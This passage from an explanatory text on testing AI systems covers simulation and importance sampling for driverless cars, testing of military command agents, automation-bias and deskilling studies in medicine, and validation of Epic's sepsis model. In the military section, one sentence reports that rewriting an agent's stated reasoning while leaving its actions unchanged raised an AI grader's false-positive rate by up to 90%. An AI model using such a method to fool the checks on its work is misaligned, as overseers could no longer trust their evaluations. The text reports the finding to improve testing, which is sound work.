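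Testers can make a better forecast by combining laboratory results with fault rates from their own service logs. Suppose the maintenance assistant answers correctly on 95% of queries without a fault, 85% when the search times out and 30% when the search returns an old version. If timeouts affect 3% of queries and old versions 0.5%, its overall success rate is

$$0.965\times0.95+0.03\times0.85+0.005\times0.30\approx 94.4\%.$$

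If old versions affected 5% of queries, the rate would fall to about 91%. The logs will probably undercount old versions, because the search returns them without an error. Testers would need to check a sample of the retrieved procedures by hand to estimate how often this happens.

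## Simulation and scenario testing

Testers can safely break the maintenance assistant's search software in a laboratory, but they can't stage a workshop fire or a motorway crash thousands of times, so they simulate such situations. Most simulated tests start from a scenario, a short description of a situation and how it develops, such as another car cutting in ahead of a driverless one.

### From the operating envelope to a set of tests

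The National Academies describe an approach in which engineers first divide the operating envelope into a catalogue of scenarios. For a driverless car, these might include turning across a pedestrian crossing and merging onto a motorway, in various kinds of weather and traffic. Engineers also analyse the hazards by asking what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. They can then require lower error rates in the scenarios where errors do the most harm. The table shows how the procedure applies to one hazard from start to finish.

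| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Describe the envelope | Motorways in daylight, on dry or wet roads |
| Identify a hazard | The car hits a vehicle that cuts in ahead of it |
| Write a scenario with adjustable parameters | Gap, closing speed, sideways speed, wetness of the road, height of the sun |
| Choose the values to run | Gaps of 5, 10, 20 and 40 metres, and four values for each other parameter |
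| Score the outcome | Whether the cars collide, how close they come and how hard the car brakes |

For the maintenance assistant, the hazard might be a technician opening a pipe that is still under pressure. The parameters could include how urgent the technician's message is and which details it leaves out.

Counting collisions is not enough to score the cut-in tests, because even an excellent driver could not avoid all of them. UN Regulation No. 157, the international rule on automated lane keeping, sets a limit. If $v$ is the closing speed in metres per second, the car must avoid a collision when the time left before impact, measured as the other vehicle enters the lane, is more than

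$$\frac{v}{2\times 6}+0.35 \text{ seconds.}$$

The first term allows for braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the second for a short delay before the car responds. The car's sensors must also have had time to detect the other vehicle moving across. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or 12 metres, so a crash would be a failure if the other vehicle cut in 20 metres ahead, but not if it cut in 5 metres ahead.

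### How much the tests cover

Five parameters with four values each give $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations, and ten parameters would give over a million. Testers who cannot run them all can choose a smaller set that includes every pair of values. With five parameters, 16 runs are enough to combine every gap with every closing speed, and likewise for every other pair of parameters. But those 16 runs include only a quarter of the possible combinations of three values, so they would probably miss a crash that happens only with a short gap, a wet road and a low sun together. Testers can add runs near the point where the outcome changes, for example with gaps between 10 and 20 metres.

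A claim to have tested 98% of scenarios means 98% of those in the catalogue and doesn't cover situations that nobody listed. One check for missing scenarios is to have teams write the requirements independently, as the National Academies suggest, and see whether they agree. Another is to compare the catalogue with logs of real use.

Testers can also use the logs to estimate roughly how often a kind of situation not yet logged will occur. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, divides the number of kinds of situation seen exactly once by the total number of situations logged. If 20 kinds appear only once among 10,000 logged situations, about 1 in 500 future situations will be of a new kind. This assumes that future use resembles past use.

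Roads and hospitals are what the National Academies call open worlds, where a system meets new things, such as a new type of vehicle or a new disease, even within the conditions it was designed for. Testers can keep some known objects out of the training data and measure how often the system recognises them as unfamiliar. But the result applies to new things the system meets after deployment only if they resemble the objects left out, and nobody can check that beforehand.

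### Sampling rare events on purpose

A listed scenario can still be too rare to appear often in realistic simulated traffic. Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs in 1 of 10,000 drives, and the car crashes in 1% of those cut-ins. Testers who sample drives at their natural frequency would need a million drives for each expected crash. If they put a dangerous cut-in into half the drives, they would need only 200, because $0.5\times0.01 = 1/200$.

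The car does not crash once in 200 real drives, of course, so testers have to correct for the extra cut-ins. They multiply each crash by the probability of that situation in real use, $P(x)$, divided by its probability in the test, $q(x)$. The estimated crash rate over $n$ tests is then

$$\hat{p}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $I_i$ is 1 if test $i$ ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. Each cut-in has a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$. One crash in 200 tests therefore gives $0.0002/200$, or one in a million, which is the correct rate. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

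Estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96 crashes, as with the road deaths discussed earlier, so testers need about 19,200 tests instead of 96 million. They can also reuse the results for a city where cut-ins are five times as common by changing $P(x)$, as long as cut-ins are no more dangerous there. Any error in the assumed frequency of cut-ins causes the same percentage error in the estimated crash rate.

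The estimate is correct on average only if every situation in which the car could crash has some chance of being tested. Even then, it can mislead. Suppose the car also crashes in one of every million ordinary drives, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true rate is now about two in a million. About 9,600 of the 19,200 tests are ordinary drives, and there is only a 1% chance that at least one of them ends in a crash. So 99 times out of 100, the testers would report about half the true rate. The other time, they would report about 100 in a million, because a crash in an ordinary drive has a weight of about 2. Biased sampling is therefore very efficient for dangers that testers know about, but does little to reveal unknown ones.

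### The demonstration in driving

Choosing what to oversample is harder when many vehicles interact over several kilometres. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network trained to make this choice. The simulated vehicles around the car being tested mostly behave as human drivers do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, the network makes one of them more likely to do something dangerous, and the researchers then reweight the results to correct for this.

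Most driving is uneventful, so a network trained on all of it learns very little about crashes. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful parts from the training data, which made up 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment. They kept moments such as a driver running a red light, according to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site.

The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

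| Test | Natural sampling | Biased sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 |

On the simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in about 1 in 310 tests with biased sampling, compared with 1 in 6.3 million with natural sampling. After reweighting, the two methods gave results that agreed within the precision of the tests, including on the types and severity of crashes. The network also worked on a second driving model without retraining and was about 1,000 times faster than natural sampling.

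The 25 million and 21 million figures are estimates of what natural sampling would need, not drives that anyone made. In the track tests, the researchers put a real car running open-source driving software among virtual vehicles. These tests used the car's real brakes and steering, but they could not show how well its sensors would detect real traffic because there were no physical vehicles around it.

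The agreement between the two methods is good evidence that the shortcut works. But both methods used simulated traffic, so the agreement doesn't establish how often the car would crash on public roads. The study also varied only the moving vehicles and the shape of the road, while a six-layer description of driving scenarios that Feng and colleagues cite also includes road signs and rules, temporary changes, weather and digital information. Training the network with another method produced crash rates that were too low, so a team adopting this approach should compare it with natural sampling in at least one setting where that is practical.

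Later work has built on the method. The best situations to oversample depend on a car's weaknesses, so *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) adapts the test environment to the car under test. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) treats dense reinforcement learning as evidence that learning methods can actively find failures. It adds risk fields, which map the danger around a car, to give the learning process more frequent and understandable guidance.

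### Errors that spread between modules

Simulation also lets testers follow an error from one part of a system to the next. Fenglian Pan and colleagues did this for a driverless car in *Reliability modeling for perception systems in autonomous vehicles* (2024). (She is not the Pan whose maintenance assistant appears throughout these examples.) In the simulated car, one module detects objects in camera images, another detects them in lidar (laser) scans, and a third, for localisation, combines the two to work out where each object is. The researchers injected errors at chosen times and with chosen probabilities. According to *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025), the main aim was to analyse how detection errors spread to localisation.

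The logs do not show whether a localisation error came from the module itself or from a bad detection, so the researchers estimate this with a statistical model. In a follow-up, Fenglian Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, use this form in a numerical example:

$$\lambda(t)=\lambda_0+\sum_{t_j<t}\alpha\beta\, e^{-\beta(t-t_j)}.$$

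Here $\lambda(t)$ is the rate of localisation errors at time $t$, and $\lambda_0$ is the rate at which the module makes them by itself. Each earlier detection error, at time $t_j$, temporarily raises the rate and causes $\alpha$ further localisation errors on average. $\beta$ sets how quickly the effect fades.

In the example, whose rates are roughly in line with those from the 2024 study, each detection module makes 0.2 errors per unit of time. The localisation module makes 0.5 of its own, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. Its total error rate is $0.5+0.3\times(0.2+0.2)=0.62$. If testers gave the localisation module perfect detections, they would measure 0.5 and miss nearly a fifth of the errors it makes in the car. Testing the modules separately would reveal the detection errors, but not how many further errors each one causes.

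The follow-up also used a simulated car, with error rates based on published measurements in bad weather. In snow, for example, the researchers injected errors into camera detection with a probability of 0.40 and into lidar detection with a probability of 0.25. In fog, both probabilities were 0.60. Their model predicted errors better than standard models that ignore how errors spread. However, it assumes camera and lidar errors are independent once the weather is known. An oddly shaped vehicle could confuse both modules at once, much as hard inputs cause separately written programs to fail together.

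### Agents for military command

The US Air Force has traditionally tested aircraft in two stages. Developmental testing checks whether the aircraft meets its specification, and operational testing checks whether ordinary crews can use it to complete a mission in realistic conditions. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) concludes that this sequence does not work for AI, which needs retraining and retesting as conditions change. It recommends investing in simulated environments, partly to cover situations where real data are scarce or hard to collect.

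In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which uses AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders, and promised to test it rigorously. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing methods allow such testing. From 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, they extracted 240 testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, including that testers can specify a system's inputs in advance and that its objective stays fixed. They argue that agents weaken all eight. They did not test any agents, and classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems.

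Two fictional examples show how a scenario catalogue can miss faults. In the first, an agent proposes two transfers of units. One moves a maintenance unit between two support areas, and the other moves the unit that screens the main force, an hour before that force goes into action. Testers who group scenarios by type of action might run only the harmless maintenance transfer. In the second example, three subagents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection respectively. Each plan is sound, but they assume different positions for the same forces, so the fault appears only when the main agent combines them.

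A third example involves an agent that decides which ships and aircraft to ask for information. If testers change the conditions, the agent may consult different sources, and the testers can't easily tell whether the new conditions or the new sources caused a worse result. Recording the source of every input helps, though it does not fully establish the cause.

Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing an approach from driving. Testers would declare a limited role for the agent, such as advising or planning under stated assumptions, sample scenarios from it, and claim coverage only of that role. They see two obstacles. The first is that weather, road type and speed describe a driving envelope fairly well, but no similar list describes a battlefield. The second is that an enemy will look for weaknesses, and can make the situations that expose them common. This is a particular problem for reweighting,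 which requires knowing how often each situation really occurs. Failure rates for individual scenarios would still be useful, but an overall rate would be hard to defend.

Scoring long simulated missions is also difficult. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised an AI grader's false-positive rate by up to 90%. They consider AI graders better suited to exploring results and choosing cases for review than to certifying a system.

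### Whether the simulator leaves out what matters

A driving simulator may omit conditions that cause failures on the road, such as spray from a lorry or worn lane markings. The National Academies warn that models trained on simulated data can do worse in the real world. Testers who use the developers' simulator may miss this problem, because the car could have learned to rely on that simulator's peculiarities.

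Testers usually respond by running some of the same scenarios on a track and comparing the results. If they stage 60 cut-ins both ways and the simulator correctly predicts in all 60 whether the car crashes, the zero-failure rule lets them claim with 95% confidence that the simulator is wrong in less than 5% of such cut-ins. But the car in the earlier example crashes in only 1% of simulated cut-ins, so its real crash rate could still be several times higher. Showing with the same confidence that the simulator is wrong less than once in 1,000 cut-ins would take 2,995 track tests without a disagreement.

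Comparing measurements from the track and the simulator gives more information per test. If a car stops an average of 1.5 metres later on the track than in the simulator, testers can correct the simulated brakes and run the scenarios again. They still have to repeat the comparison on wet roads before relying on wet-road simulations.

Testers can use road data to check whether simulated traffic behaves like real traffic, for instance by comparing how often drivers brake hard. CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* describes sensors at junctions in Ann Arbor and Detroit that record the speed and direction of vehicles and pedestrians to support Mcity's simulations. Such data are scarce for the rare situations that make simulation necessary, so testers depend on track tests and, later, on records of real driving for those situations.

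UN Regulation No. 157 allows manufacturers to use simulation, especially for scenarios that are hard to create on a track or road. Manufacturers must show that the simulator is valid for each scenario, including how well its results match physical tests. Simulation cannot replace the track tests that the regulation requires.

That regulation covers only lane-keeping systems on motorway-type roads. A broader UN regulation on automated driving was due for a vote in June 2026. General UN guidelines on automated driving combine simulation with track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring in service. They call for assessing what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the system and envelope under test.

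## Experiments with the people who use the system

When the maintenance assistant shows a superseded procedure, one technician may notice the old date while another starts work straight away. Testers can't tell from the assistant's output how often each will happen, so they need to watch technicians use the assistant. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) use "user entropy" to mean the variety in how people phrase requests, interpret answers and adapt their work. They object that most model tests treat this variety as noise to remove, although it can determine whether a deployment succeeds.

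### People alone, AI alone and both together

The basic experiment measures how well people do alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well people do with its help, all on the same cases. Some of the AI's answers must be wrong, because otherwise a person who accepted everything would get a perfect score. Researchers can wait for the AI to make mistakes or insert wrong answers themselves.

If people answer once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards, researchers can also measure how they use the advice. Researchers count how often people who were wrong switch to the AI's correct answer, and how often people who were right keep their answer when the AI is wrong. An ideal user would score 100% on both measures, while someone who always followed the AI would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

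Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw the answer from CORA, an AI system that searches medical texts and cites its sources. With CORA, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched to CORA's answer in 64.3% of the cases where it was right and they had been wrong, and kept their own answer in 64.6% of the cases where CORA was wrong and they had been right.

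The paper's counts also make it possible to work out how CORA did alone.

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| CORA wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians therefore did better with CORA than without it, but worse than if they had accepted every answer it gave. But these were exam-style questions, and a physician in a clinic can examine the patient and learn things the AI doesn't know.

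In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found a wider gap with an older model, GPT-4. They randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without its help. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

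People who know less about a subject may have more to gain from a language model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In a case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with the model were right, compared with none of those without it.

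### Medical advice for the public

Members of the public know less about medicine than medical students, but they don't necessarily gain more from using an LLM. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine that they had the symptoms in a written scenario. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Doctors had agreed the right answers beforehand.

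The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots or to a control group. People in the control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. These were leading models when the experiment took place, between August and October 2024, but are now well out of date.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
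|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| AI-simulated people using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named one, nearly half of the control group would have.

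The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. Users added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, the user often left it out of the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Users were barely better than chance at picking the correct ones.

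The models were also inconsistent. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words. A model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

A doctor would ask about symptoms the patient hadn't mentioned. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A benchmark that provides a complete case summary doesn't test whether a model can take a history.

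When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with AI models playing patients, the results were better and much less varied. How well the simulated patients named conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to how well real people did. Developers can use simulated users to find faults cheaply, as with the simulated customers in Thinkingbox, but shouldn't use them to estimate how well real people will do.

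The 60-percentage-point gap was in naming conditions, which matters less to a patient than choosing the right action. For actions, the gap was about 12 points, and the models alone were wrong nearly half the time. The participants were healthy people paid £2.25 to act out common complaints, and someone in real pain might describe the symptoms more fully or less clearly.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with members of the public using newer models. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested how well models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 judge how urgently patients need care, but it used written scenarios and no human users. Newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms, which would remove one cause of the gap. Bean and colleagues were unsure whether higher benchmark scores would lead to better results with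 real users.

### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept wrong advice from an automated system. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

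Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice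 may have been larger.

Agreement with a wrong answer is not always automation bias, because a physician might have made the same mistake alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, allowed for this by running the AI in the background even when physicians could not see it. Thirteen family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, and doctors who could not see it did so 38.8% of the time. The difference of 17 points is the better estimate of the AI's influence, though it was not statistically significant. Overall, the AI raised the share of consultations with a correct diagnosis among the doctor's top three from 62.3% to 74.6%. (One of the researchers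 works for the company that makes the system.)

Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. Physicians in Chanda's study resisted CORA's wrong answers in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of its citations supported the answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Trusting a supported answer was reasonable, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found support and 65.8% of the others. The number of cases is small, and the researchers did not randomly assign citations to answers. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to think its citations supported it.

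One possible remedy is to tell people which answers need checking. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with ChatGPT-5.1 and 72 physicians who had been trained in AI. Again, three of six recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial does not separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The light may also work less well in practice, because other models can probably detect a planted error more easily than a natural mistake that they would make themselves.

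### When the AI gets worse partway through

People may learn to trust a system while it works well and then keep trusting it after it gets worse. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) proposes the Resilience Stress Test to measure how much of people's performance survives such a change and how much recovers. Liu developed the test using data from five earlier studies with 1,074 participants in total, and ran no new experiment.

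The clearest example is an experiment in which participants chose chess moves in 30 positions with advice from an AI. For one group, the advice was right 80% of the time in the first 20 positions and 20% of the time in the last 10. For another group, the rates were reversed. The table shows how often the first group's final choice was a good move.

| Positions | Quality of advice | Good moves | Share of earlier performance |
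|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | 80% right | 69.6% | 100% |
| 21–25 | 20% right | 20.8% | 30% |
| 26–30 | 20% right | 32.8% | 47% |

If $q_0$ is performance before the change and $q_k$ is performance in each of $K$ equal periods after it, the share of performance kept is

$$1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\left(1-\frac{q_k}{q_0},\,0\right).$$

For the chess players, this is the average of 0.30 and 0.47, or about 0.385. They regained 12 percentage points between the two later periods. But among players whose earlier scores were high enough to compare, only about 8% got back to 90% of their previous level. The moves they chose before seeing the advice got no worse, so the positions had not become harder.

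The starting point of 69.6% includes the benefit of good advice, so a player who noticed the change and ignored the AI from then on would probably still show a loss. A low score therefore does not mean that players were worse off than without any AI. Testers should also report how people perform unaided.

Liu used a simpler comparison for three studies that mixed right and wrong advice, and included only the cases where the AI was wrong.

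| Task | People | Right before advice | Right after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging art | 244 | 51.2% | 34.0% |
| Dermatology, by professionals | 223 | 51.0% | 43.9% |
| Planning trips | 258 | 47.3% | 45.7% |

The dermatology professionals lost less accuracy than the people judging art, but they also used the AI less. They switched to its correct answer in only about 10% of the cases where they had been wrong, compared with 31% for art. Among the people judging art, those who best resisted wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right. A warning that makes users distrust all of the AI's advice would therefore look good in a test that contained only wrong advice.

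In trip planning, people given complex tasks did much worse after wrong advice than people given simpler ones, but most of that difference was already there before they saw the advice. Without the earlier answers, researchers might have blamed the AI for errors caused by the difficulty of the task. The fifth study used logic problems and gave some participants a tutorial. Those who had misjudged their own ability became better at judging it, but the tutorial made no detectable difference to how participants performed when the AI was wrong.

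Testers could run a similar test on the maintenance assistant. Technicians would use it on practice equipment for several days, and the testers would then switch its search to an old index without telling them. The testers would record how many wrong repairs followed and how long it took someone to report a problem.

### Whether people lose skill

A person meant to catch the AI's mistakes, or take over when it fails, must still be able to do the job alone. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined this ability at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find polyps. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and after its introduction. The share in which endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4%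 to 22.4%. The 19 endoscopists were all very experienced, averaging almost 28 years in practice.

This was an observational study, so something else that changed over those months may have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for factors they had not recorded. The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

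*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss of skill in Norway. The researchers followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Experienced endoscopists found such a polyp in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2% after it was removed. Inexperienced endoscopists improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI, but after it was removed their rate was not detectably different from where it started, after adjustment for differences between patients.

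The Norwegian trial had the advantage of a comparison planned in advance, but the order of its phases was not randomly assigned either. Its margin of error for experienced endoscopists is also wide enough to include a fall to about 23%. Together, the two studies make loss of skill a risk worth monitoring but don't establish how common it is. A hospital could monitor it by scheduling some sessions without AI and tracking each endoscopist's detection rate.

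### When human review makes a system safer

Organisations often argue that an unreliable system is acceptable because a person checks its output. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, the reviewer corrects a share $c$ of those errors, and the reviewer replaces a share $f$ of the right answers with wrong ones. The error rate after review is

$$e(1-c)+(1-e)f.$$

In Chanda's study, CORA's error rate $e$ was 12.5%. The physicians corrected 34% of CORA's errors but ended with a wrong answer in 10.4% of the cases where CORA was right, so the error rate after review was 17.4%. Adding a person can therefore make results worse, although these physicians had not been asked to act as reviewers and might have overruled CORA less often if they had known how accurate it was.

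The more accurate the AI is, the more careful the reviewer must be not to change right answers to wrong ones. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases and the reviewer corrects 80% of its errors, review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer changes fewer than about 0.8% of the right answers to wrong ones. This matters less when the reviewer can pause the work and check instead of giving a different answer, because a false alarm then only causes a delay.

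A reviewer also needs information that does not come from the AI. A technician who sees only the text of a superseded procedure cannot tell that it is out of date. With a register of current procedures, the technician could check in a few seconds with little expertise. Judging whether a procedure is technically sound is much harder. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations from the AI do not reliably help.

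Reviewers need enough time to check answers, but having it does not guarantee a good check. The physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. Reviewers in a busy service may have much less time. If checking an answer takes five minutes and the assistant handles 30 queries an hour, one reviewer can check only 12 of them. Demand can also rise suddenly, as it did for Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco power cut.

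The reviewer must also be skilled enough to find the right answer alone. Experience reduced the harm in Dratsch's experiment, and *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation of decisions in breast imaging, found much less automation bias among residents with more training. But skilled people tend to struggle with the same cases as the AI. Before seeing CORA's advice, Chanda's physicians were wrong on 27% of the questions CORA got right and 48% of those it got wrong. If their errors were unrelated to CORA's, the physician and CORA would be expected to both be wrong in 27 of the 736 decisions, but they were both wrong in 44.

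An organisation that relies on review should therefore measure how often reviewers catch errors, by planting known errors among real cases and stopping any that reviewers miss before they cause harm. The zero-failure rule applies to reviewers too, so catching all of 20 planted errors is only weak evidence that a reviewer rarely misses one.

### What short experiments miss

Experiments usually contain far more wrong advice than a deployed system would give. Planted errors made up half the recommendations in the Pakistani trial and 30% of the last 40 suggestions in Dratsch's. If the maintenance assistant showed a superseded procedure once in 1,000 queries, a technician who asked 20 questions a day would see one about every 50 working days. After weeks of correct answers, the technician might well stop checking dates, and a one-day experiment could not reproduce this effect.

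Participants might also check more carefully than usual because they know that researchers are watching, or less carefully because a mistake on a written case harms nobody.

The AI can also change the job. Schwartz and Waters describe a workplace study in which people using generative AI took on a wider range of tasks and their work became more intense and fragmented. If the maintenance assistant saved ten minutes per repair, a manager might schedule more repairs each day, leaving technicians less time to check its answers than they had in the experiment.

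## Trials at the place of use

A trial at the place of use runs the system with the data, staff and workload it will have in service. Medicine has the most developed sequence of such trials. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, sets out six stages, from the developer's own tests on past records to surveillance after release. The table covers the four stages between those two.

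| Stage | What it adds | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| External validation on past records from a new site | Accuracy on patients the developer did not use | Whether live data arrive complete and on time |
| Silent trial on live cases | Faults in the data feed, length of warning, number of alerts | How staff respond |
| Limited release to a few users | What staff do with the output | Whether patients do better than they would have without it |
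| Randomised trial | The effect on patients or workload | Rare harms, and effects at very different sites |

### Past records from a new hospital

The best-known external validation tested the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, which sells health record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

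In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 27,697 of the university's own patients, across 38,455 hospital stays. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance, but the AUC at Michigan was 0.63. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). Only about 840 of those involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Doctors had given antibiotics in time in all but 183 of the cases it caught, so even a perfect response to every alert could have sped up treatment in only 7% of all sepsis cases.

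University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap in accuracy to how Epic labelled sepsis cases. Epic used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on such labels by detecting signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. Singh did not think Epic had miscalculated, but thought its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

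Results at other hospitals varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the model and got an average AUC of 0.65. One of those studies covered nine hospitals, where the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so a hospital could not have predicted its own result from the average. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

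### The second version of the sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It was built with a different method, and each health system can retrain it on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems that had all retrained it. The researchers set the threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

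| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Cases with no usable score before onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version did better than the original at every site. But with Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, so each hospital has to set its own threshold.

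The last column is there because the model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. If Michigan's figures included these patients, the threshold would catch about 42% of all cases there ($0.6 \times 0.7$). False alarms also remained common. If every score above the threshold counted as an alert, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

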